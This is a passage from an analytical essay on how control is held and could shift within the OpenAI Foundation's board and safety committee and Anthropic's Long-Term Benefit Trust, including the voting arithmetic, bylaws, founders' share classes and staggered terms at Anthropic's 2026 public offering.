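The second doubt was about resources. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had dedicated staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". A part-time committee without its own staff depends on the company to tell it when something has gone wrong.

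Most directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. OpenAI considers every director except Altman independent. Not For Private Gain counted six Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, another large customer. Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Vélez and Vince lead companies that buy OpenAI's products.

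Those six hold a majority on both the company's board (six of nine seats) and the Foundation's (six of eleven). But their ties vary a great deal. Taylor's business depends on access to good models, whereas a contract with OpenAI probably matters little to a bank as large as BNY. The six also have no obvious common interest, since customers would like lower prices and investors in data centres would like more spending.

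Christiano brought a different kind of independence. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, dated September 9, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that rapid progress in AI would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk enough. He said that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour it can verify.

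The board deserves credit for electing someone who says this in public. But the appointment reveals little about how the board would behave if a single seat decided control. In Moisson and Tirole's basic model, only a bare majority has a reason to pass over the best candidate. Nine directors sit on both boards and two do not, so the nine could accept a critic without risking their majority.

### Six votes of eleven

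The Foundation's board is self-perpetuating. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a public filing the nonprofit had to make in California, contains its early bylaws, dated January 2016. Under these bylaws, the directors are the corporation's only members. They elect one another every year, set the number of seats, and can remove a director at any time with or without cause. Only they can amend the bylaws.

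OpenAI has since changed these rules, which in 2016 allowed no more than seven directors. The current version may be stricter about removal, but the calculation below uses the 2016 rules.

Six of the eleven directors make a majority, so they could meet and dismiss the other five that day. They could also do this without a meeting or notice, because the bylaws let members act by written consent if enough of them sign to carry the vote. A quorum is also a majority, so if only six directors attended a meeting, four could elect or remove a director.

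The directors' terms give them little protection because they last one year and all end together. Even if OpenAI now allows removal only for cause, six directors could decline to re-elect their opponents at the next annual vote, whereas removal would need eight votes if it now took two-thirds of the whole board. A mayor needed up to four years to replace a hostile majority on the hypothetical water board. On OpenAI's board, a majority that already agrees does not have to wait, and a minority has no date on which it can expect to win.

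A minority can still grow if the other directors elect people who later side with it. The table shows how many new supporters the minority would need.

| Supporters already on the board | New supporters needed if they replace opponents | New supporters needed if the board adds seats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 (for 7 of 13) |
| 4 | 2 | 4 (for 8 of 15) |
| 3 | 3 | 6 (for 9 of 17) |
| 2 | 4 | 8 (for 10 of 19) |

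The board elected six people between March 2024 and September 2026, an average of one every five months. At that pace, a group of three directors could gain control in fifteen months if each new supporter replaced an opponent, or in thirty if each took a newly added seat. Both figures assume that the other eight directors keep electing the group's allies, either by mistake or because they like the candidates for other reasons. A chief executive who suggests most of the candidates would have the best chance of getting them to do so.

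Departures could also shift control of the board, as they did in 2023. If the board were split six to five and one of the six left, it would be tied and could not agree on a successor. If a second left, the five would have a majority of the remaining nine and could fill both seats. Two departures within a year would not be unusual, since Simo and Summers both left in 2025.

The last row shows Kolter and Christiano's position. The agreements guarantee two directors who owe no duty to the company, but those two would need four others to vote with them to control the Foundation. Their votes can change the outcome only when the other nine directors disagree.

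### Remaking the committee

Whoever controls the Foundation's board also controls its safety committee. Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority of the directors in office decides how members join and leave any committee, so six directors could replace the entire safety committee at once.

Neither agreement fixes the committee's size, sets its members' terms or limits the reasons for removing them. The chair is the only member who cannot sit on the company's board. If the four members from September 2024 have all stayed, Christiano is the fifth, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who also sit on the company's board, have three of the five votes. The chair can put a release on the agenda but cannot stop it alone.

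The table shows what six Foundation directors could do under the old bylaws, and whether they would have to tell the attorneys general first.

| Decision | Main limit in the agreements | Advance notice required? |
|---|---|---|
| Elect or remove Foundation directors | Two must be off the company's board | No |
| Replace the committee's members | Chair must be off the company's board | No |
| Replace the company's directors | Most must be independent, in that board's judgement | No |
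| Change the committee's authority | It must keep its power to halt releases | Yes, if the change is material |
| Give up the special shares | None; the Foundation's board may decide | Yes, probably 21 days as a change of control |

The notice duties protect the committee's formal powers much better than they protect the members who use them. A majority that wanted faster releases would therefore have little reason to reduce those powers. It could instead replace Kolter with another Foundation director who had never asked for a delay, and the committee might then not use its powers, even though it still had all of them.

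The memorandum sets a deadline for a second outside director to be serving only on the Foundation's board, but it sets no minimum period for the arrangement. The attorneys general presumably meant it to continue, and moving Christiano to the company's board the month after the deadline would look like bad faith. The rule about the chair is firmer because it has no such deadline.

### What the attorneys general could stop

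Delaware's summary promises its attorney general advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but the full texts require notice of only a few specific changes, according to Not For Private Gain's comparison. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change in the company's mission, or a charter amendment that weakens the special shares. California also requires notice before either headquarters leaves the state. Neither state's list includes a new board majority, though the summary's wording sounds broad enough to cover one.

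Notice gives the attorneys general three weeks to hire experts at the Foundation's expense, negotiate or ask a court to intervene, though it does not give them a veto. That could be enough to stop a sale or a charter amendment, because the directors would not yet have acted. The memorandum remains in force until both sides agree to end it, so a new majority could not cancel it on its own. Disputes go to the state court in San Francisco.

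The attorneys general can also act without a notice. They can sue if the Foundation breaks a specific promise, for example by putting the committee's chair on the company's board. They can also enforce the directors' duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that this would, in principle, cover appointing company directors who undermine the mission or releasing a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

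Other people would struggle to take the place of the attorneys general. Musk asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf, but the attorney general refused, as OpenAI told a federal court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The Foundation's beneficiary is humanity as a whole, and in Delaware only the attorney general represents that beneficiary.

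A gradual change in the board would be the hardest thing for the attorneys general to stop. When the Baptist trustees in Missouri changed their charters, they broke a written clause that the courts could enforce, though it took many years. If OpenAI's directors elected six colleagues who cared less about safety, and those six then chose a more accommodating committee, nobody would have broken a clause. An attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the directors had betrayed the mission, probably by showing what they said to one another when they chose the new members.

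## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2021 to October 2026

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees who own no part of the company. The trustees do not sit on Anthropic's board, whereas nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors but was slow to do so. Directors it chose first held a majority of the board in April 2026, and one of them resigned 38 days later.

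### The original rules

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had law professors and practising lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. In 2023 the company amended its charter and created Class T shares, which only the trust may hold.

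Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped draft the trust's rules as Anthropic's outside lawyers, and they explain them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's shares let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company met fundraising targets. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years whatever happened. It also gave its newer investors a board seat.

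Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve an aim instead of named people. Its aim, like the company's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In most trusts, the named beneficiaries can sue if the trustees neglect them. In this one, the company can enforce the terms in court, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

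Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees have elected their own successors since then, which makes the trust a self-perpetuating board. Anthropic said when announcing a later appointment that trustees hold no shares and are paid only for their time and service. Before electing anyone, trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but don't need their consent.

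Trustees serve for one year because Morley, Berger and Simmerman wanted them to re-evaluate one another often. The short term also means that a majority who dislike a trustee's views need to wait at most a year for that trustee's term to end, and they can then replace the trustee without giving a reason. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that trustees can renew their terms without limit.

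The designers provided three ways to change the trust or its powers. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also make changes without the trustees' agreement, which Anthropic called a failsafe. The required supermajority would rise as the trust's power grew, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

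### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, can remove them, and are the only people who can sue them for neglecting their duties. Anthropic argued that these powers push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Becoming a public benefit corporation allowed its directors to weigh other people's interests but did not change who chose the directors.

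Anthropic thought this mattered more for AI than for most products. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but someone who suffers from a misused AI model may never have dealt with its maker. The trust was supposed to act as a shareholder on behalf of such people. Anthropic did not expect it to interfere in everyday business. As an example of the trust's role, Anthropic described making sure that executives had reasons to test a new model carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release it first.

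Anthropic started the trust gradually for two reasons. It believed that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks become more important as the company's effects on society grow. It also regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes. It included the failsafe for the same reason, since a flawed design would have been dangerous if nobody could undo it.

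That argument is reasonable, but because of the failsafe, Anthropic's trustees could not rely on a veto over changes, the protection that worked best for the Missouri Baptist Convention. The convention recovered three agencies because their charters required its consent to any change.

### Was the trust powerless?

In 2024 critics concerned with AI safety argued that the trust might have no real power. Under its failsafe, a supermajority of shareholders could overrule the trustees, but nobody outside could judge this rule without knowing how large the supermajority had to be. A few big investors might hold enough shares to reach it. Even if shareholders never used the failsafe, trustees who knew about it might avoid doing anything shareholders disliked. The critics also pointed out that Anthropic often cited the trust as a reason to believe it would put safety before profit. They could not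 think of a good reason to withhold the required percentages unless the figures were embarrassing.

Anthropic answered part of this by saying that Amazon and Google, each of which then owned less than 15% of the company, held no voting shares, so their stakes would not count towards the supermajority. This ruled out the most obvious investors but did not identify who held the votes that would count.

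Two years later, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no clause in the company's charter letting shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The charter also mentioned a separate voting agreement that the trust appeared to have signed, and loops thought it might limit which directors the trust could choose. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, described the trust's rules as still undisclosed. Four days later, the company filed for its public offering with a new set of override rules.

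The critics objected that Anthropic was asking outsiders to rely on a safeguard they couldn't inspect, and for three years they were right. They never proved that the trust was powerless, and there is no public sign that shareholders had used the failsafe by October 2026.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who criticised the powers of OpenAI's board, worry that trustees like Anthropic's have too much power. According to Fortune (2026), they call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream maker's independent board. If they are right, giving shareholders a failsafe is a strength of the Trust's design.

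### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people served on the trust between 2023 and October 2026.

| Trustee | Background when appointed | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
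| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment, former judge | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
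| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

Shah is the only founding trustee left. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one seat was still empty when Stubbs joined on October 21. The trust has not had five members since Matheny left in December 2023. The trustees then took eighteen months to elect anyone, and the trust had only three members for most of the time from April 2024 to October 2026.

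The first two trustees to leave were Matheny, who wanted to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano, who left to work at the US government's AI Safety Institute and later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Neither departure had an obvious connection to control of Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms", and both praised the company when they left. Because terms last one year, though, an outsider can't tell whether a trustee chose to leave or the other trustees declined to renew the term.

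The trustees' backgrounds also changed. Christiano had spent his career on the technical problem of keeping AI systems under human control, but none of the four trustees in office in October 2026 had. Their experience was in global health, foreign policy, economics and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have.

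But a job history is only a rough guide to what someone will do. Bernanke recommended a 2025 book which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, so he may take the danger more seriously than many people who work on AI. Fontaine's field, national security, was one that Anthropic had wanted represented from the start. The trust's main task is choosing directors, so it may need people who can judge executives more than it needs researchers.

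### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar's departure is harder to assess than the others because he left to work for Anthropic. He became a trustee in January 2026 and in August became the company's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations. Anthropic announced that he had stepped down from the trust to take the job, so he did not hold both posts at once.

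Trustees own no shares so that they have nothing to gain from pleasing the company. But the prospect of a senior job is also a financial interest, and a much larger one than a trustee's fee. Cuéllar's move to Anthropic is more awkward because he was one of only three trustees left after Bahl and Robinson's departure when two new directors joined the company's board in February and April. Those directors help supervise Anthropic's chief executive.

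Nothing public suggests that he was thinking about the job when he voted. In January he was planning to return to Stanford University that summer to lead a research centre. Anthropic could also fairly say that he was a good person to hire because he knew the company well and believed in its mission. Still, other trustees now know that such a move is possible.

This turnover is not in itself evidence of capture, because the nine people have varied careers and do not obviously share an allegiance. Better evidence would be a record of who proposed each trustee, whether management objected to anyone the trustees wanted, and whether trustees who disagreed with the company lost their seats at the next annual vote. The strongest evidence would be a change in behavior, such as earlier trustees pressing Anthropic to delay models and later ones no longer doing so. The trust has published none of this,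 so outsiders can neither establish capture nor rule it out.

### A right used late

The trust's record of electing directors is easier to check.

| Director chosen by the trust | Background | Joined | Trust-chosen directors on the board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Head of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | 1 of 4 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | 2 of 5 |
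| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | February 2026 | 3 of 6 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Head of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | 4 of 7 |

The trust was due to choose its first director in autumn 2023. It chose Kreps on May 29, 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Under the timetable at the time, the trust would gain the right to fill a second seat in July 2024 and a third in November, which would have given it a majority on a five-seat board. Longterm Wiki dates Hastings's appointment to May 28, 2025, so for six months the trust had the right to fill three seats but had filled only one.

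The third seat may already have been held by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. If so, the trustees would have had to replace her to take up their board majority immediately.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reported the third appointment on February 13. Anthropic did not say at the time who had chosen Liddell, but loops concluded by elimination that the trust must have, because shareholders elected the two Amodeis and the investors' director, Yasmin Razavi. When Narasimhan joined on April 14, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

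Seventeen months had passed since November 2024, but Anthropic had not broken its promise, because the four years it had allowed ran until 2027. Still, an appointer who wants control usually takes it at the first chance, as Ron DeSantis did at New College and Abigail Spanberger did at the University of Virginia. The trustees' delay suggests they did not see themselves as a rival to management. Because of the delay, people the trust had not chosen held most board seats for most of the period in which Anthropic became one of the largest AI companies.

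The directors' backgrounds also matter. All four of the trust's choices have run large organisations, and none came from AI safety. On the day Anthropic announced the appointment of Kreps, a software executive, it also announced that Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI risk, was leaving the board to focus on his job at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. A supporter of these choices could reply that OpenAI's directors in 2023 had the opposite mix of experience, and that it helped them little.

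### The empty seat

Kreps resigned on May 22, 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left six directors, three chosen by the trust and three by the shareholders. Control of the board shifted because a seat became vacant, as had happened at OpenAI in 2023.

Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he was a director, which he was, and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Suppose the six directors had split evenly over whether to release a risky model. Without the tie-break rule, the trust's three directors could have blocked the release by denying it a majority, but the rule let Amodei's side approve it with three votes. When one trust-chosen director resigned, the trust's remaining directors therefore lost both their majority and their ability to block.

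The rules allowed this, but nobody has reported a vote that divided the board this way, and directors chosen by the trust might well agree with the founders on most things. The tie-break would also not have helped Amodei in a vote on his own dismissal, where he would have a conflict of interest, although a tied motion would fail anyway.

The trustees could have solved the problem at any time by electing someone. They had still not done so on October 7, more than four months after Kreps left, when loops urged them to act. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor later that month. Finding a good director for a company about to go public takes time, and the trust was short of members that summer. But leaving the seat empty weakened the trust's position on the board at least as much as a hostile appointer could have.

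### Three trustees and four directors

Trustees elect trustees by majority vote, and the trust elects four of the company's seven directors. With five trustees in office, any three who vote together control the trust and, through it, most of the seats on the board.

If three trustees agree, they can elect an ally to any vacancy and decline to renew the other two within a year. They can then replace the company directors that the trust elects without waiting for their terms to end, because the trust can also remove those directors. Staggered terms would have slowed both steps.

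Vacancies further reduce the number of votes needed for a majority. If a majority means most of the trustees in office, as the rule Zinner describes suggests, then two votes were enough whenever the trust had three members, as it did when Liddell and Narasimhan joined the board. Since Stubbs arrived, the trust has had four members, so a majority again takes three votes, and two trustees can block any choice for the fifth seat.

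A group with no trustees would need to get three allies elected to a full trust. The trustees made four appointments in the sixteen months from June 2025, so at that pace three would take about a year. As at OpenAI, this assumes the other trustees keep electing the group's candidates.

Control of the trust matters less than these numbers imply, though, because its board majority is only one seat. If all seven seats are full and the Amodeis and Razavi vote together, they need to persuade just one of the trust's four directors. While Kreps's seat was empty, they didn't need to persuade anyone. Management can therefore be safe from the trust without winning over three trustees, as long as the directors the trust picks always include someone inclined to side with the founders.

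### Consulting the company

Anthropic has a part in choosing the trustees who elect members of its board, which gives it a slow way to influence the trust. Its board selected the five founding trustees. The trustees have elected four more so far, and they consulted the company before each election, which gave Anthropic a chance to object.

Consultation can influence who joins the trust even though the trustees are free to ignore the advice they receive. The trustees might have three equally good candidates for a seat, and the chief executive might have doubts about one, perhaps because that person has called for a halt to AI development. The trustees would lose nothing by choosing one of the other two. If the same thing happened at the next two vacancies, most of the trustees would be people the chief executive had no doubts about, even though no trustee had given way on a matter of principle.

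W.A. Criswell was equally free to ignore the list of names that Southern Baptist staff gave him in the 1960s. The public evidence of influence is weaker at Anthropic. The company quoted Fontaine as saying that conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the trust had convinced him that it took the risks seriously. The founders evidently meet at least some candidates, but a sensible candidate would want to meet the founders before accepting the post.

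There are good reasons for the trust to consult management about new trustees. Trustees depend on the company for information, and executives would share less if they thought a new trustee would leak secrets or had a grudge. Morley and colleagues present the rule as a way to balance the trustees' independence with accountability. Those reasons are strongest when the company and the trust broadly agree. If they disagreed about whether to release a dangerous model, the trust would need members willing to defy management, and such candidates are the most likely to have worried management during the consultation.

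## Anthropic as a public company: founders, employees and the trust, since October 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to choose four of the company's seven directors, but the offering changed who chooses the other three. Previously, holders of common stock elected two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred stock elected the third, Yasmin Razavi, according to loops. Now Anthropic's seven founders can decide all three elections with a single special share.

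### Five classes of stock

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking shareholders to approve the new structure. Anthropic then described it in its October 26 prospectus.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes together | Yes |
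| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own, the Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Shareholders decide most matters by general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust's share carries no general votes. The founders' 50.1% of general votes lets them win almost any general vote, but they cannot use it to elect or dismiss the trust's four directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the founders' and the trust's powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote.

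The founders' voting power is much larger than their financial stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The company's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the total. Those figures imply roughly 17 billion shares in all, so the seven founders together own about a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share.

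Selling more stock to the public doesn't reduce the founders' voting power either. It only divides the other 49.9% of the votes among more shares. The same happens when Amazon or Google sells Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, because the stock then converts to Class A and gains a vote.

A majority of the Founder LLC's members decides how to vote the Class F share. The members are the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If they can't reach a majority, the LLC must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders split theirs, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. For example, if Class A holders favor a candidate by 60 to 40, the LLC's 50.1% also divides 60 to 40, and the candidate wins.

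### Overruling the trust

Under the 2023 failsafe, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could overrule the trust. In the public company, insiders hold this power. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

Employees have a say through their Class E stock. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to use this stock for tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. According to Popular AI, its holders vote on specified protections. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) calls changes to the structure "wickedly tricky" because several parties have to agree.

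How well the employees' vote protects the trust depends on how large a majority it requires and on whether employees would ever oppose the founders. OpenAI's experience suggests they might not, since more than 700 of its staff sided with the chief executive against the board within days of his dismissal in November 2023. Anthropic's employees also work for the people who would be asking for their votes, and many presumably own shares that a cautious board could make less valuable. But some may have joined because of the company's stated mission and might refuse to weaken a body that exists to protect it.

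The employees who vote will also change over time. If Anthropic doubles its staff, at least half of its employees will be people hired since the offering. Managers decide whom to hire, so they gradually choose the people whose agreement the founders need, even if nobody intends this. This resembles the turnout campaigns in the Southern Baptist Convention, where the winning side changed who came to vote.

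The override could also protect against capture of the trust itself. If a faction won three of the trust's five seats and started electing reckless directors, the founders and employees could undo the damage. Nobody holds a comparable power over the OpenAI Foundation's board. But founders and employees could also use the override against a trust that was doing its job, for example to release a model over its objections, and they would probably describe this as a correction.

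### The board's committees

Nasdaq, where Anthropic lists its shares, normally expects independent directors to handle a company's board nominations, but it exempts controlled companies, in which one holder can elect most of the directors. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the nominating committee.

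The company is exempt from a rule about independence because of the power an independent trust holds over it. The exemption makes little difference for the three seats that the founders control, because the Founder LLC could reject any candidate it disliked anyway. It could matter more for the trust's seats. The trustees choose those directors, but they have to consult the company first, and five part-time trustees may well welcome a list of names from a committee that has already searched for candidates.

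In October 2026, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, who had worked in the Trump White House. The trust chose both, and neither is an Anthropic executive, whereas OpenAI's first safety committee included its own chief executive. Neither has a background in AI safety, although Narasimhan, as head of a drug company, has had to judge whether products that can kill people are ready for sale. The committee can act only if both members agree, so either can block it.

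The committee's powers over a dangerous model are less clear. OpenAI's safety committee has written authority to halt a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for Anthropic to defer to its board on such a decision. The trustees are further removed from these decisions because, as Popular AI notes, the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Morley and colleagues explained that the 2023 charter entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain important board actions, but this did not let them veto those actions. Trustees who disagreed with a release would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them.

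### The founders leave one by one

The Class F share lapses once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The table assumes that the founders leave the LLC one at a time over the next twenty years. It shows how many of the remaining founders would have to agree at each stage, and whether they could tie if none abstained.

| Founders left in the LLC | Needed for a majority | Possible tie | Who decides the three general seats |
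|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No | Founders |
| 6 | 4 | 3 to 3 | Founders, or Class A holders after a tie |
| 5 | 3 | No | Founders |
| 4 | 3 | 2 to 2 | Founders, or Class A holders after a tie |
| 3 | 2 | No | Founders |
| 2, for the first 90 days | 2 | 1 to 1 | Founders, or Class A holders after a tie |
| 2 or fewer, after 90 days | None | None | Class A holders |

Until the share lapses, each founder's departure leaves the same 50.1% with fewer people. Today Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, need two other founders to form a majority. With five founders left they would need one, and with three left they would need no one else. They may not always vote together, but the rules don't require the remaining founders to be a varied group.

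A departure can also change the result of a vote even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the seven founders divide four to three in favor of a candidate for the board. If one of the four leaves the LLC, the founders are tied at three each, and the Class A holders decide. If one of the three leaves, the candidate still wins, four to two. Departures had already shifted control in this way on OpenAI's board in 2023 and on Anthropic's in May 2026.

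After the lapse, the Class A holders elect three directors and the trust still elects four, because the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Before the lapse, the founders can check the trustees, because they choose almost half the board and, with the employees, can overrule the trust. Afterward, any three trustees who agree will choose the majority of the board, with no founders' bloc to restrain them.

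This makes the trust more attractive to a patient faction than it looks today. If a faction won three trustee seats in 2027 and used them right away, it would face three directors chosen by the founders, and might well provoke the founders and employees into overruling it. It would face much weaker opposition if it won the seats quietly and waited for the founders to leave. It would have plenty of time, since the trustees elect their own successors every year. The wait has no fixed end, because the founders could stay in the LLC for decades, or five of them could leave within a year or two.

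### Three groups, three-year terms

Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will also divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms, and one group will come up for election each year. With seven seats, that means one group of three and two groups of two.

The Reuters report describes this as a change to the whole board, so the trust's four directors would presumably belong to the groups too. Without them, the three other directors would form groups of only one each. Whether the staggering would slow the trust down depends on whether it could still dismiss its directors at will. On the prospectus's cover, Anthropic says the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" them, and doesn't mention a need for cause. If that power is unchanged after the switch, the trustees could replace all four directors in a day, regardless of how long was left in their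 terms.

Delaware's default rule for staggered boards, by contrast, lets shareholders remove directors only for cause. If it applied to the trust, a new majority of trustees would have to wait for the terms of the trust's four directors to end. Each of the three groups of directors includes at least one of the four, so replacing them all would take three annual elections, or between two and three years. The trustees would need all four seats for a majority on the seven-member board. The staggered terms would then protect the company's directors from a captured trust, but would equally protect bad directors from trustees who wanted to correct a mistake.

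Even without staggered terms, ordinary shareholders could never elect a majority while the trust keeps its share, because only three seats are open to them. The three-year terms would matter most if the trust's share disappeared as well. Somebody who had bought most of the Class A stock would then need to win two annual elections, at least a year apart, to take four of the seven seats. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the share disappearing, and for it passing to somebody who doesn't care about Anthropic's mission.

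Hostile bidders faced the same obstacle in the takeovers that Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian studied, and none overcame it through elections. In a later Delaware case, Airgas, such a board held out even after losing the first election. Air Products, an industrial gas company, began a hostile bid for its rival Airgas in February 2010. Airgas had nine directors in three groups and a poison pill, which makes buying more than a set fraction of a company ruinously expensive unless its directors consent.

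In September 2010 Air Products' candidates won all three of the seats up for election on Airgas's board. Airgas's chief executive lost his seat, and the board added a tenth seat to bring him back. Shareholders had also voted to move the next annual meeting forward to January, which would have let Air Products win a second group of directors within four months. Delaware's Supreme Court struck that down because it would have cut the sitting directors' terms short. The three new directors then examined the final offer of $70 a share and agreed with their colleagues that it was too low. In February 2011 a judge allowed Airgas to keep its poison pill, and Air Products gave up.

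The bidder was defeated by the delay and by its own nominees, who owed their duty to Airgas and voted against the bidder once they had seen Airgas's figures. Directors elected by Anthropic's founders or by its trust may likewise side with the other group, so a count of seats is an imperfect guide to how the board will vote. Airgas's shareholders benefited from the refusal, since another company, Air Liquide, agreed in 2015 to pay $143 a share.

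One case can't show whether staggered boards are usually good for a company, and researchers have disagreed about that for twenty years. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2005 that companies with staggered boards were worth less than comparable companies without them. Directors may do worse when they are protected from quick removal, or weak companies may be more likely to adopt staggered boards. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe followed companies as they changed their rules, and found in 2017 that value tended to rise after a company adopted a staggered board. A year later, Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon tested both results and found no reliable effect in either direction. Most plausibly, the effect varies from company to company.

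Most large American companies have moved to electing every director each year, which makes directors more responsive to shareholders on matters such as pay and strategy. Anthropic would deliberately do the opposite. The dispute over value has limited bearing on its choice, because none of these studies measured whether a staggered board keeps a company faithful to a public purpose. The takeover evidence is more relevant. It gives good reason to expect that three-year terms would hold off a hostile buyer for at least a year, but it does not give much reason to expect more protection than that if the buyer is able to wait.

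### Protection from investors, and from everyone else

Anthropic justifies this structure by arguing that its mission will sometimes cost it money. Delaying a risky model could lose customers to a rival, and if shareholders elected the whole board, they could replace directors who accepted that loss. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from such pressure. In the prospectus, as KSL quotes it, the company describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It is planning so far beyond their time because it also wants to keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

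Giving founders extra votes is no longer unusual. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among technology companies listed since 1980, those with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4. This is some comfort to Anthropic's new investors, but founders of promising companies can demand better terms, so good prospects may explain both the extra votes and the returns. The data also don't measure whether founders with extra votes look after anyone besides their shareholders.

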